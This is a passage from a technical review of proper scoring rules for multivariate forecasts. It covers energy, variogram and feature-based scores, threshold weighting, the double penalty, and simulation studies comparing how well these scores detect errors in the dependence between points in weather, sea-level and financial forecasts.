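A model trained on the energy score had the lowest energy score in four of the five tests. The comparison favours these models because they were trained to minimise the score used in the test, but in the same four tests one of them also had the lowest average CRPS. At ten hours ahead on the sphere, the single output beat every ensemble. Bülte and colleagues also report that their models become unstable when run on their own outputs for long periods.

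The one-hour forecasts on the sphere show why an evaluator should not rely on the energy score alone. The normal version had a better energy score than the single output, even though its 95% intervals contained fewer than 3% of the true values. Its predicted variances had shrunk towards zero, and the logarithmic score of its pointwise normal distributions was about 2.3 × 10¹⁰. The energy score penalises an overconfident value according to its distance from the truth, whereas the logarithmic score also depends on how small the predicted variance is. Separate experiments are needed to test how well the energy score detects wrong dependence.

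Training on the energy score took 1.5 to 3 times as long per pass through the data as training with the other methods, because each case needs several outputs. According to *TORNADO* (2026), most such methods work directly on the grid, so they also need more computation as its resolution rises. Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, consider that uncertainty methods that act during training need too much computation for large problems on irregular grids. They leave a finished network unchanged and fit a Gaussian process to its errors, which gives calibration competitive with that of an ensemble of separately trained networks with a fraction of the computation.

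## Scores for chosen features of a curve

The energy score evaluates the whole curve, but a poor score does not show whether the forecast peak was too low, too late or too broad. An evaluator can identify the problem by scoring such features separately, and can add the scores if the user wants a single number. The sum is easy to interpret because each term refers to one feature. It is usually proper but not strictly proper, because a wrong forecast can have all the chosen features right.

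### Transforming, scoring and adding

The threshold scores described earlier, such as the CRPS of the first crossing time, are instances of a general method that Pic and colleagues set out. The evaluator chooses rules T₁, T₂, … that each turn a curve into something simpler. After applying each rule to every ensemble member and to the outcome, the evaluator scores the results with proper scores S₁, S₂, … and adds them up:

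S(F, y) = Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(Tᵢ(F), Tᵢ(y)), with weights wᵢ ≥ 0.

The sum is proper because the true distribution minimises the average of every term. In the simplest case, Tᵢ is the value of the curve at point i and the sum is the pointwise CRPS. The terms may have different units, such as degrees for the height of a peak and hours for its timing, so the weights also convert between units. The evaluator has to fix the weights before seeing the outcomes. With the squared error as Sᵢ, the score assesses only the mean of the feature. The absolute error assesses only its median, while the CRPS assesses its whole distribution.

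The rule has to act on each member before any averaging. Suppose outcomes come from B, the zigzag forecast from the four-point example. Every possible outcome has a maximum of 1, but the mean of B's two members is 0 at every point. If the evaluator compared the maximum of the mean curve with the observed maximum, the honest forecaster would always have a squared error of 1, while a forecaster certain of (1, 1, 1, 1), which never happens, would have an error of 0. Taking the maximum of each member first gives the honest forecaster an error of 0 as well. Pic and colleagues find a similar fault in the ensemble version of a method that compares the structure, amplitude and location of rain areas on maps. Its three components use the forecast mean in ways that do not suit a mean, so the true distribution does not get the lowest average penalty.

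A feature here is a quantity computed from a single curve, such as the variance of its values along one stretch, which measures how much the curve fluctuates there. The variance of the forecast distribution at one point is not such a feature. No proper score can target it alone, although a score can assess it together with the mean.

As with a single reduction, the sum is strictly proper if one rule is reversible (injective) and the evaluator scores its result with a strictly proper score and a positive weight. Most useful features are not reversible, because their purpose is to simplify. Strict propriety without a reversible rule takes very many features. Pic and colleagues prove, in the preprint of their paper, that every kernel score is half a sum of squared errors, each comparing the forecast mean of some feature with its observed value. For a single number x and the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x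 − x′)²/2), the features are

Tₗ(x) = xˡ exp(−x²/2) / √(l!), for l = 0, 1, 2, …

This endless list determines the whole distribution, but hardly any user would want to know the errors in its individual entries.

A short list of meaningful features makes a ranking easier to explain. Pic and colleagues simulated four faulty forecasts with similar average CRPS. Only the biased one had a higher expected squared error of the mean than the true distribution, and the other three matched it exactly. A forecaster who sees both scores therefore knows whether the mean needs correcting.

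### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed a feature score for the dependence between points, because they considered the energy score's ability to detect wrong correlations limited. In geostatistics, a variogram describes how much the values at two places typically differ. The variogram score compares these differences for every pair of grid points:

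VS(F, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p − |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p)².

Here E is the average over the ensemble members, p is a positive power and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair (i, j). In terms of the general method, each feature is |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p and the evaluator scores it with the squared error.

In the four-point example the outcome is 1 everywhere, so all differences between its points are 0. Both members of A are also flat, so A scores 0. Under B, points 1 and 3 always differ by 2 from points 2 and 4, which gives eight pairs, counting each in both orders. With p = 0.5 and all weights equal to 1, each pair contributes (√2)² = 2, so B scores 16. The scores are the same when the outcome is −1 everywhere.

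The power p controls how much large differences count. The table shows the contribution of one pair when the forecast is certain.

| Forecast difference | Observed difference | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 25 | 4,225 |

At p = 2, the variogram score depends on the forecast only through its means, variances and correlations, and a few pairs with large differences can dominate the sum. At p = 0.5, the score is less sensitive to outliers, has the same units as the curve and requires only that the forecast has a finite mean. The documentation of the R function *variogram_score_multivariate* lists 0.5 and 1 as typical choices, with 0.5 as the default.

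The weights determine how much each pair of hours contributes to the score. A day of 24 hourly values has 276 pairs, but only 23 of them are neighbours. With equal weights, neighbouring hours have 8% of the total weight, and most of the rest goes to pairs that may be only weakly related. Weights proportional to the inverse of the distance raise the neighbours' share to 35%. For solar power, Golestaneh and colleagues use both equal weights and weights equal to the past correlation between two hours. Both choices keep the score proper because they do not depend on the day's outcome.

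The variogram score does not detect errors that leave the average differences between points unchanged. A forecast that gives (9, 9, 9, 9) with certainty gets a perfect score of 0 when the outcome is (1, 1, 1, 1). Because the formula uses absolute differences, the score also does not detect a curve that slopes the wrong way. A temperature profile that cools by 1 degree per step has the same absolute differences as one that warms by 1 degree per step, so the score cannot distinguish normal cooling from an inversion.

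A forecast can even get the size of the differences wrong every time and still have the same expected score as the true distribution. Suppose the air is 4 degrees warmer at one height than at another on half of all mornings, and equally warm on the rest. At p = 0.5, the average of the transformed difference is ½ × √4 = 1. A forecast of exactly 1 degree every morning has the same average, and so the same expected score. Scheuerer and Hamill also proposed versions that use the CRPS or the absolute error in place of the squared error. With the CRPS and p = 1, the true distribution scores 1 on average and the forecast of 1 degree scores 2. Using signed instead of absolute differences would also make the score sensitive to the direction of the slope.

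Adding a strictly proper score to the variogram score with any positive weight gives a strictly proper score, but it may barely change the ranking. For example, if the added term is 0.01 times the energy score and the outcome is (1, 1, 1, 1), A scores 0.01, a forecast that puts all its probability on (9, 9, 9, 9) scores 0.16, and B scores 16.02. The second forecast is 8 units too high at every point but still scores much better than B. Reporting the average CRPS next to the variogram score makes this bias clear, because the second forecast has a CRPS of 8 at every point and B has 0.5.

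### What other features detect

The table gives the CRPS of forecasts A and B for seven features when the outcome is (1, 1, 1, 1). The scores for windows and steps are averages over all windows or steps. If several points share the maximum, its position is the first of them.

| Feature | Detects errors in | Leaves out | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Overall amount | Distribution along the curve | 2 | 4 |
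| Average over each window of two points | Local level | Pattern inside a window | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step from each point to the next | Slopes, ramps, inversions | Equal bias at all points | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum | Height of the peak | Timing of the peak | 0.5 | 0 |
| Position of the maximum | Timing of the peak | Height of the peak | 0 | 0.25 |
| Number of points above 0 | Time spent above a level | Distance above the level | 1 | 2 |
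| Power of the fastest oscillation | Roughness | Timing and overall level | 0 | 4 |

When the outcome has a maximum of 1, B gets a better score than A for the maximum because B always predicts 1. When the outcome is −1 everywhere, B's score is 2. If A is the true distribution, the average scores are 0.5 for A and 1 for B.

The best feature to score depends on how the forecast will be used. Pic and colleagues mention total rainfall over a river basin for flood risk, and the highest and lowest temperatures for crop yields. For epidemics, the time of the peak is a natural target, but it can be unstable. If two waves are almost equally high, a small measurement error can move the observed peak by months. Smoothing every curve in the same way before finding its maximum can reduce this problem.

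An evaluator can also treat each window as a small curve and average the windows' energy scores, which gives the *patched energy score*. With one-point windows it equals the average CRPS, and with a single window covering the whole curve it equals the ordinary energy score. For windows of two neighbouring points, A scores 0.71 and B scores 1.29. The score reflects the pattern inside each window but not the dependence between distant parts of the curve.

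Spectral power describes how quickly a curve varies. Any curve on a grid is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the power at a frequency is the squared size of that wave. In the table, the fastest wave is the zigzag, and its power is (y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄)²/4. Moving a pattern along the curve does not change its spectrum if the values that leave one end re-enter at the other. For example, the curves (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0) have the same spectrum, so a spectral score can detect that a forecast is too smooth but not that its peak is in the wrong place.

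Wavelets are short waves with a definite position, so they suit curves whose roughness changes along their length. In work reviewed by Pic and colleagues, Buschow and colleagues summarised rainfall maps by their average wavelet spectrum and compared forecast and observed spectra with the energy score, which is proper. A variant that uses the earth mover's distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, is not proper. For a single observed number, this distance is the CRPS without its second term, so it favours overconfident forecasts.

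Some features must be adapted to the quantity being forecast. Solar output rises and falls every day even under a clear sky, so whether it exceeds a fixed threshold depends mostly on the time of day. Golestaneh and colleagues therefore measure the gap between each curve and the highest output expected at that hour, which they estimate with the 99% quantile. One of their events occurs if the gap stays above a threshold from 10 to 12 o'clock. Another occurs if the largest and smallest gaps between 9 and 13 o'clock differ by more than the threshold. They use the Brier score to assess the forecast probability of each event.

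Golestaneh and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 on a power scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, an ensemble of randomly selected past days got the best Brier score for both events across three neighbouring sites together. Their dependence model did better than this ensemble at thresholds above 0.2 for the long-lasting event and above 0.3 for the ramp event. The ranking again depended on the threshold, because past days predicted common events well but rare events poorly.

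### Energy scores for extreme curves

Sometimes the user cares about every feature of a curve, but only for curves that cause damage. These may not contain any extreme value, since several days of moderate rain can also cause a flood. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, extend the threshold-weighted CRPS to such cases. Their threshold-weighted energy score is

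twES(F, y) = E‖v(X) − v(y)‖ − ½ E‖v(X) − v(X′)‖.

The *chaining function* v changes the curves before the evaluator measures the distances between them. For single numbers, the evaluator can derive v from the weight on each threshold, as in the earlier example of replacing values below r with r. According to *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), there is no such standard choice of v for several values at once.

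Suppose each curve gives daily rainfall over three days, and a total of at least 10 millimetres causes a flood. The function v could leave flood curves unchanged and replace all others with (0, 0, 0). The outcome is (4, 4, 4), which is a flood. The first ensemble consists of (5, 3, 4) and (9, 0, 0), and the second of (9, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2). Only the first ensemble contains a flood.

| Score | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
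|---|---|---|
| Ordinary energy score | 2.88 | 3.62 |
| Weighted, floods defined by the total | 2.40 | 6.93 |
| Weighted, daily values below 8 replaced with 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Defining floods by the total widens the gap between the ensembles. Replacing low daily values removes the gap, because both ensembles then consist of the same two curves, (9, 8, 8) and (8, 8, 8). The evaluator therefore has to choose v to reflect how the damage arises.

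The weighted score is proper for every v, because it is an ordinary energy score after a transformation. Allen and colleagues prove that it is strictly proper if and only if v is reversible. A score that focuses on floods usually doesn't meet this condition and doesn't need to. The example maps all dry curves to one curve and leaves the floods unchanged, so the score assesses the whole forecast distribution of floods but ignores how the remaining probability is spread among dry curves. The drawback is that the score jumps at the boundary. If the outcome is 3.4 millimetres a day and the forecast is certain of 3.3, the outcome's total is just above 10 and the forecast's is just below. The ordinary energy score is 0.17 and the weighted one is 5.89. A v that changes gradually near the boundary would reduce this jump.

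Another construction, the *outcome-weighted* score of Holzmann and Klar, drops the members outside the region of interest and computes the energy score only when the outcome is inside it. This avoids the forecaster's dilemma because the evaluator selects forecasts and outcomes by the same criterion. In the rainfall example, the first ensemble keeps only the member (5, 3, 4) and scores 1.41. It would get the same score if it gave the flood a probability of 1% instead of 50%. Holzmann and Klar therefore suggest adding a score for the probability of the event, such as the Brier score, which is 0.25 here. The second ensemble has no member left and therefore no score. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (2022) points out that this makes outcome weighting difficult for ensembles of several variables.

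Allen and colleagues also propose *vertical re-scaling*, which multiplies the similarity between two curves by each curve's weight. If every weight is either 0 or 1, this gives the same score as applying a function v that maps all curves with weight 0 to one fixed curve. Vertical re-scaling lets the evaluator specify the weights directly, and ensembles with no member in the region still get a score.

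### The double penalty

Because of the double penalty, a forecaster who misplaces a peak can score worse than one who predicts no peak. Let B be the sum of the squared departures of the observed peak from the normal level. If a forecast with no spread predicts the same peak at a place where it doesn't overlap the observed one, its squared distance from the outcome is 2B, while that of a flat forecast at the normal level is only B.

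The penalty for smaller displacements depends on the width of the peak. For a bell-shaped peak with standard deviation σ and a displacement of s, the squared distance is

2B (1 − exp(−s²/(4σ²))).

This equals B when s = 2σ√(ln 2), or about 1.67σ, which is 71% of the peak's width at half its height. A forecast epidemic wave that is four weeks wide at half its height scores worse than a forecast of no wave if it is more than 20 days early or late. For a burst of rain an hour wide, the limit is 42 minutes. The energy score gives the same limits for a forecast that gives a single curve with certainty, because it is then the square root of the squared distance.

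The formula roughly matches the shift experiment by Skok and Pic, in which a forecast with a displaced bump was no better than one with no bump once the shift reached about 15 points. Their bump has σ = 10, for which the formula gives 16.7 points. The mean squared error, the average CRPS and the energy score all rose at first with roughly the square of the shift, then levelled off once the bumps no longer overlapped.

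The dependence within the ensemble also affected the energy score. Skok and Pic generated smooth members, whose departures from the forecast mean hardly changed along the curve, and jagged members, with no correlation between points more than 5 apart. A small displacement raised the energy score more for jagged members, and a large one raised it more for smooth members. They suggest that smooth members have errors in the same direction along the whole curve, which may increase their distance from the outcome.

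The double penalty does not make these scores improper. Suppose a spike of height 1 is equally likely to occur at any of four points and the values elsewhere are 0.

| Forecast | Average energy score | Average CRPS per point |
|---|---|---|
| Four members, each with the spike at a different point | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Certain of the mean curve, ¼ at every point | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Certain of no spike | 1.00 | 0.25 |
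| Certain of a spike at point 2 | 1.06 | 0.38 |

The honest ensemble has the best score on both measures. The certain forecast of a spike at point 2 scores badly because it allows for no other timing. An ensemble whose members place the peak at different times avoids most of the double penalty. The penalty is mainly a problem when comparing imperfect forecasts, such as a detailed one with overconfident timing and a smooth one with no peaks.

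### Making scores tolerate displacement

Averaging over windows before scoring is the simplest remedy, and the score stays proper because the evaluator averages the members and the outcome in the same way. A window whose weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ widens a bell-shaped peak from standard deviation σ to √(σ² + τ²). For σ = 10 and τ = 20, the shift at which a flat forecast scores as well as a forecast with a misplaced peak increases from 17 to 37 points.

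Averaging over narrow windows that don't overlap may not help when a forecast puts a spike in slightly the wrong place. Suppose the forecast is (0, 2, 0, 0) and the outcome is (0, 0, 2, 0). With one window for points 1 and 2 and another for points 3 and 4, the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the forecast is still wrong in both windows. Adding an overlapping window for points 2 and 3 changes the averages to (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the displaced spike then scores the same as a flat forecast of zero. With overlapping windows of three points, both averages are ⅔ for the forecast and for the outcome, so the displaced spike gets a perfect score.

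Pic and colleagues tested window averages on simulated maps with random errors in the forecast mean or spread at each point. The average CRPS rose clearly with the size of the errors. The CRPS of the window averages rose less, and larger windows made it less sensitive to the errors. But a forecast can vary widely inside a window without affecting this score, as long as the average is right, so Pic and colleagues recommend using such scores together with others. The zigzags of B are an example of such variation, because they average to 0 in every window of two neighbouring points.

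Another remedy is to score the position and height of the peak separately, each with the CRPS. A bump displaced by 15 points has a position error of 15 and a height error of 0, while a flat forecast has a height error equal to the bump's full height. These scores are proper, and the user can see how much each error contributes. If the two scores are added, their weights set how many hours of delay are as bad as one degree of error in height. Separate CRPS values do not measure whether the forecast links the two features correctly, for example by making late epidemics larger. The energy score of the pair (position, height) does, provided the evaluator first puts both on comparable scales.

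Curves without a peak also need a peak position. An evaluator could set it to a fixed value beyond the end of the curve, as with a missing first crossing. Scoring the position only when a peak occurs would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, unless the evaluator also drops the members without a peak.

A third option is to align the curves before comparing their shapes, but this can easily make the score improper. Suppose the evaluator shifts the whole ensemble to wherever it gets the best energy score and reports that score. In the spike example, suppose also that a curve shifted off one end of the grid re-enters at the other. The honest ensemble still scores 0.53 after any shift, because it already has a spike at every point. But the evaluator can always shift the certain forecast of a spike at point 2 onto the observed spike, so it scores 0. The falsely certain forecast gets the better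 score because the evaluator has used the outcome to correct its timing.

Alignment remains proper if each curve's own shape determines how far it is shifted. The evaluator can shift every member and the observed curve so that their maxima are at the same place, and keep the original positions of the maxima as an extra feature. If every curve has a single highest point and wraps around when shifted, the position and aligned shape together determine the original curve. The energy score computed jointly on position and shape, with fixed scales, is then strictly proper. Curves that do not wrap around lose values at one end and have gaps at the other, which the evaluator has to fill by the same rule for members and outcomes.

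## Experiments on which scores detect a wrong joint forecast

The energy score is strictly proper, so with enough cases it can detect any error in the dependence between points. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, though Scheuerer and Hamill designed it to respond more strongly to such errors. Evaluators usually have only a few dozen or a few hundred cases, and either score can then miss an error that it would detect with more. Researchers have tested the scores' sensitivity by simulation since 2013 and have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measured it in different ways.

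### A change of 7 per cent

Pinson and Tastu (2013) simulated pairs of normally distributed values with mean 0 and variance 1. They gave the forecast a wrong correlation and recorded the relative change in the energy score, which is the increase in the average score as a fraction of the true distribution's average score. Even when the two values were perfectly correlated and the forecast treated them as independent, the score rose by only 7%, as Alexander, Coulon and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021). Pinson and Tastu concluded that the energy score detects errors in the mean but responds weakly to errors in variance, and most weakly to errors in correlation. Scheuerer and Hamill's simulations with 5 and 15 points supported this, and many forecasters became wary of the score.

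A small relative change in the score can still be easy to detect. When the correlation is perfect, the expected energy score is 0.80 for the true distribution and 0.86 for the independent forecast. The difference averages 0.059, with a standard deviation of 0.017 across cases. The independent forecast scores worse for more than 99.99% of outcomes, so a few cases would be enough to detect the error.

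Relative change also depends on where a score has its zero. Adding 10 to every energy score would not change any ranking but would reduce the 7% change to about 0.5%. The true distribution has a variogram score of 0 in this example, so the relative change in that score is infinite. In the four-point example, when forecast A is true, B's energy score is 83% higher than A's and its variogram score is infinitely higher in relative terms, yet a single outcome is enough for A to beat B on either score.

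Whether a score can tell two forecasts apart depends on the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is the average difference between their scores divided by the standard error of that average. A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. The statistic grows with the square root of the number of independent cases.

### The same simulation with a significance test

In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Florian Ziel and Kevin Berk repeated Pinson and Tastu's simulation with 512 cases and 16,384 members per forecast. Forecasting a correlation of 0.3 when the true correlation was −0.8 changed the energy score by about 5%, the variogram score with p = 1 by about 25%, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's means, variances and correlations, by about 175%.

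The test statistics were much closer together. With a true correlation of 0, the energy score gave a statistic of about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The limits were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score has an advantage because it is equivalent to the logarithmic score for normal forecasts. All three scores still need many cases, because a statistic of 4 from 512 cases corresponds to 2 from 128 and 1 from 32.

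Ziel and Berk then tried a harder problem, based on household electricity use. Someone takes a shower every morning at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, so exactly one of the three hourly values has a peak of height 5, plus random noise. One wrong forecast gives each hour an independent 1/3 chance of a peak. Its marginals are right, but it has no peak on 30% of mornings and three peaks on 4%. Another has the right means and covariances but is normal, so it has no distinct peaks. With 32 cases, the energy score gave average statistics between about 4 and 14 for all seven wrong forecasts. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to detect at least one.

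Two combinations of the CRPS with a score for the copula also separated all the forecasts. In a larger test with nine hours and 16 cases, only the energy score still separated them all. The researchers concluded that it performs best of the scores they tested.

That advantage depended on large ensembles. In the three-hour problem, the variogram score was close to its best with 16 or 32 members, whereas the energy score needed about 1,000 for some wrong forecasts and possibly more than 16,000 for the hardest two. ECMWF's ensemble has 51 members. The energy score may need fewer members than this, because Ziel and Berk estimated the average distance between members from only as many pairs as there were members, which is noisier than using all pairs.

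They also forecast monthly airline passenger numbers a year ahead. They altered one model to make two versions, one in which successive random errors always went the same way and one in which they alternated, much like A and B. The average CRPS was about 28.3 for all three. The energy score was 121 for the original model and 197 and 203 for the altered ones. There were only 19 forecasts, with overlapping periods, but the test statistics were above 26. The energy score therefore responds clearly to large errors in dependence.

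### Financial forecasts

Alexander and colleagues wanted models closer to those used in practice, so they fitted eight models to daily data on exchange rates, US interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each set. On each test date they treated one model as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes from it and scored all eight models on them. They repeated this with each model as the truth. They measured discrimination as the average score of the eight models divided by the true model's score, and counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome.

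| Score | Average ratio to the true model's score | Outcomes on which a wrong model beat the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 1.23 | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 2.79 | 31–32% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 5.30 | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 2 | 78.13 | 50–54% |

The ratios are averages over all data sets and all choices of the true model. The error rates are for the case where the true model had changing volatility and correlations.

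The variogram score with p = 2 has by far the highest ratio and the worst error rate. It sometimes ranked wrong models first even when averaged over 5,000 outcomes. Large differences count so heavily at this power that a few big market movements can dominate the average. In the exchange-rate data, the largest single ratio was about 4,700 at p = 2, compared with 17 for the energy score.

The error rate avoids this problem but ignores the size of the differences. A wrong model might score slightly better than the true one on most days and much worse on a few, so that its average score is still worse. Alexander and colleagues therefore also compared averages over 100 outcomes. The variogram score with p = 0.5 then sometimes gave a better average to the wrong model most similar to the truth. The energy score sometimes did so for that model and two others. This evidence favors the variogram score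 with p = 0.5 and does not rely on ratios.

The conflict with Ziel and Berk is smaller than it appears. They tested the variogram score only with p = 1, and at that power its error rate in the financial data was about the same as the energy score's. In their simulations with pairs of values, they also changed the mean, variance or correlation separately, whereas the financial models usually differed in several ways at once, partly because some learned from the last 250 days and others from the last 2,000.

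### Which errors each score detects

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested one kind of error at a time. They built 19 kinds of wrong forecast and adjusted the size of each error so that the logarithmic score, computed from the exact densities, would detect it 80% of the time from 30 cases. They then measured how often the other scores detected the same errors, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows some of the results for the best ensemble size, averaged over the numbers of points tested. Ranges in the table cover two ways of computing the same score.

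| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high at every point | 77–84% | 76–83% | 10% | 38% |
| Variance too small at every point | 45–57% | 50–61% | 78% | 31% |
| Variance too small at one point | 40% | 10–11% | 70% | 30% |
| Positive correlations missing everywhere | 8–9% | 21–25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlations missing within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
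| One part of a mixture distribution missing | 9% | 9–10% | 8% | 7% |

The energy and variogram scores are about equally poor at detecting correlations that are missing everywhere. The variogram score is much better than the energy score at detecting a wrong variance and much worse at detecting a wrong mean. Its sensitivity to variance probably explains part of its success with the financial models, which differed in volatility. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is best at detecting wrong correlations, but the simulated data were normal, which suits it, and it needs more ensemble members than there are points on the curve.

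Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of cases to detect missing correlations as reliably as the logarithmic score does from 30. Small ensembles make detection harder. With fewer members than points, detecting even a wrong mean took about 300 cases. Evaluators of time-series models commonly have far fewer cases. The six standard data sets that Marcotte and colleagues list have 5 to 57 test cases, with 240 to 60,000 values per forecast and 100 to 1,000 members. The electricity data set covers 5,790 points in time, but evaluators typically use only 7 test windows.

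The errors behind these figures are deliberately hard to detect. If an error affects every point, Marcotte and colleagues shrink it as the number of points grows, to keep the logarithmic score's detection rate at 80%. The falling detection rates therefore do not mean that an error of fixed size becomes harder to detect on a longer curve.

Marcotte and colleagues fitted a model to solar power data with 9,864 values per forecast, treated the model as the truth, and introduced three faults. They used 30 cases and 100 ensemble members, and estimated how much profit the manager of a network of solar plants would lose by planning with each faulty forecast.

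| Fault | Lost profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dependence removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The energy score always detected the missing dependence but usually failed to detect the added constant, the opposite of its reputation from Pinson and Tastu's simulation. The constant was the most damaging fault, and of these scores only the CRPS detected it reliably.

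### A sea-level forecast worse than climatology

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found that scores gave sharply conflicting results for a real forecast. They trained a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into possible outcomes, to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges between Maine and Florida. Each curve shows sea level along the coast. The model was trained on data from 1993–2018 and produced 500 members from each of 184 starting weeks in 2022–2025, for 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. The reference forecast was 500 past sea-level patterns from the same time of year.

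The model's CRPS skill was positive at every lead time but fell as the lead grew. Its energy skill was positive at short leads and slightly, but not significantly, negative at 8 and 12 weeks. Its variogram skill, with p = 0.5, was negative at every lead, so by this score the model was worse than picking past weeks at random.

Howard and Barnes shuffled the ensemble by randomly reassigning the 500 values at each station among the members. This removes any dependence between stations but leaves the marginals and the CRPS unchanged, so every change in a score comes from dependence.

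To see how the test works in the four-point example, suppose A is the true distribution and each forecast has many members, split evenly between its two curves. After shuffling, both forecasts consist of independent values of 1 and −1.

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 |
| A or B after shuffling | 1.34 | 6 |
| B | 1.83 | 16 |

Shuffling makes A worse, because its dependence is right, and makes B better, because no dependence is better than the wrong one.

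Howard and Barnes applied the test to the diffusion model and to the reference. Under the energy score, the contribution of dependence was small and barely larger for the model than for the reference. Under the variogram score, the contribution was much larger for the model at every lead, even though the model's total skill was negative. They conclude that the model's dependence is informative but wrong, and that the energy score is hardly sensitive to the error.

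Another explanation also fits the numbers. The model has a worse variogram score than the reference, and shuffling worsens its score more, so the gap between them is even larger after shuffling. Because the shuffled ensembles differ only in their marginals, at least part of the model's deficit comes from the marginals.

Small biases could have this effect, because the variogram score also depends on the forecast means. The two most strongly correlated stations, Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, have a correlation of 0.98 and showed the largest deficit. Suppose a forecast has the right spread and correlation there, but is a tenth of a standard deviation too high at one station and a tenth too low at the other. Its expected CRPS rises by only 0.5%, but its variogram score for the pair rises by 27%, because sea levels at the two stations normally differ by only about a fifth of a standard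 deviation. Howard and Barnes suggest instead that the model overstates the correlation, which could also produce a large deficit. Scoring the model again after removing the average error at each station would help decide between the two explanations.

The reference may also contribute to the disagreement. If sea level rose between the training and test periods, the past patterns would be too low, which would worsen their CRPS and energy score. An equal rise at all stations would not change their variogram score.

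### The Lorenz-96 experiments

To test whether the model had too little data, Howard and Barnes trained diffusion models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data from Lorenz-96, a set of equations for 40 values on a ring that imitates the chaos of the atmosphere. They used 500 test cases, with 20 members in each forecast. Five days ahead, more data improved both the CRPS skill and the variogram skill, but the gap between them remained. Ten days ahead, the CRPS skill kept growing with more data while the variogram skill stayed near zero. A simple linear regression showed the same pattern.

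They then compared three kinds of 500-member ensemble at five days and divided the variogram skill by the CRPS skill.

| Ensemble | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| True equations, very small changes to the starting state | 1.02 |
| True equations, same spread as the diffusion model | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Neural network giving one forecast per starting state, with varied starting states | 0.42–0.58 |

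A perfect forecast does not always have a ratio of 1, so Howard and Barnes's inference that the gap comes from learned models, rather than from chaos or ensemble forecasting as such, is not convincing. Suppose a forecaster can predict the same share of the variance at each point and of the variance of the differences between points, and issues exactly the right normal distribution for the rest. The table gives this forecaster's skill relative to climatology, with p = 0.5.

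| Predictable share of the variance | CRPS skill | Variogram skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

A perfect forecast has the same kind of gap, and the gap widens as the outcome becomes less predictable. So variogram skill near zero at ten days does not prove that a forecast has the wrong dependence. The ensembles run with the true equations probably also had more skill than the diffusion model, which alone would raise their ratio. A fairer comparison would use forecasts with the same CRPS skill rather than the same spread.

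This objection does not apply to the sea-level result. A perfect forecast can't have negative variogram skill except by chance, so something was wrong with that model.

### Good joint forecasts from pointwise training

Alet and colleagues found the opposite with FGN, the global weather model they trained on marginals alone. They compared it with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind diffusion model trained on the joint distribution. Both models produced 56-member forecasts up to 15 days ahead throughout 2023.

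They evaluated the joint forecasts with the CRPS of features that depend on several values at once, not with the energy or variogram score.

| Quantity scored with the CRPS | FGN's average improvement on GenCast |
|---|---|
| Each value separately | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions 120 to 3,828 km wide | 8.7% |
| Maxima over the same regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential, a measure of height, between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

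FGN also predicted the average tracks of tropical cyclones about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead. Its fields varied realistically at most scales, but some had a faint honeycomb pattern from the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that the network's few random inputs force some false correlations between neighbouring points.

Regional averages are a good test for missing dependence. A forecast that treated 100 almost perfectly correlated cells as independent would give their average about a tenth of the right spread. FGN's results rule out such an error. They do not show how much of FGN's advantage over GenCast comes from dependence, because better marginals also improve the forecast of a regional average. The evaluator could separate the two effects by rearranging GenCast's values at each point into the rank order of FGN's members. This ensemble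 would have GenCast's marginals and FGN's dependence, so any difference between its score and GenCast's would come from dependence alone.

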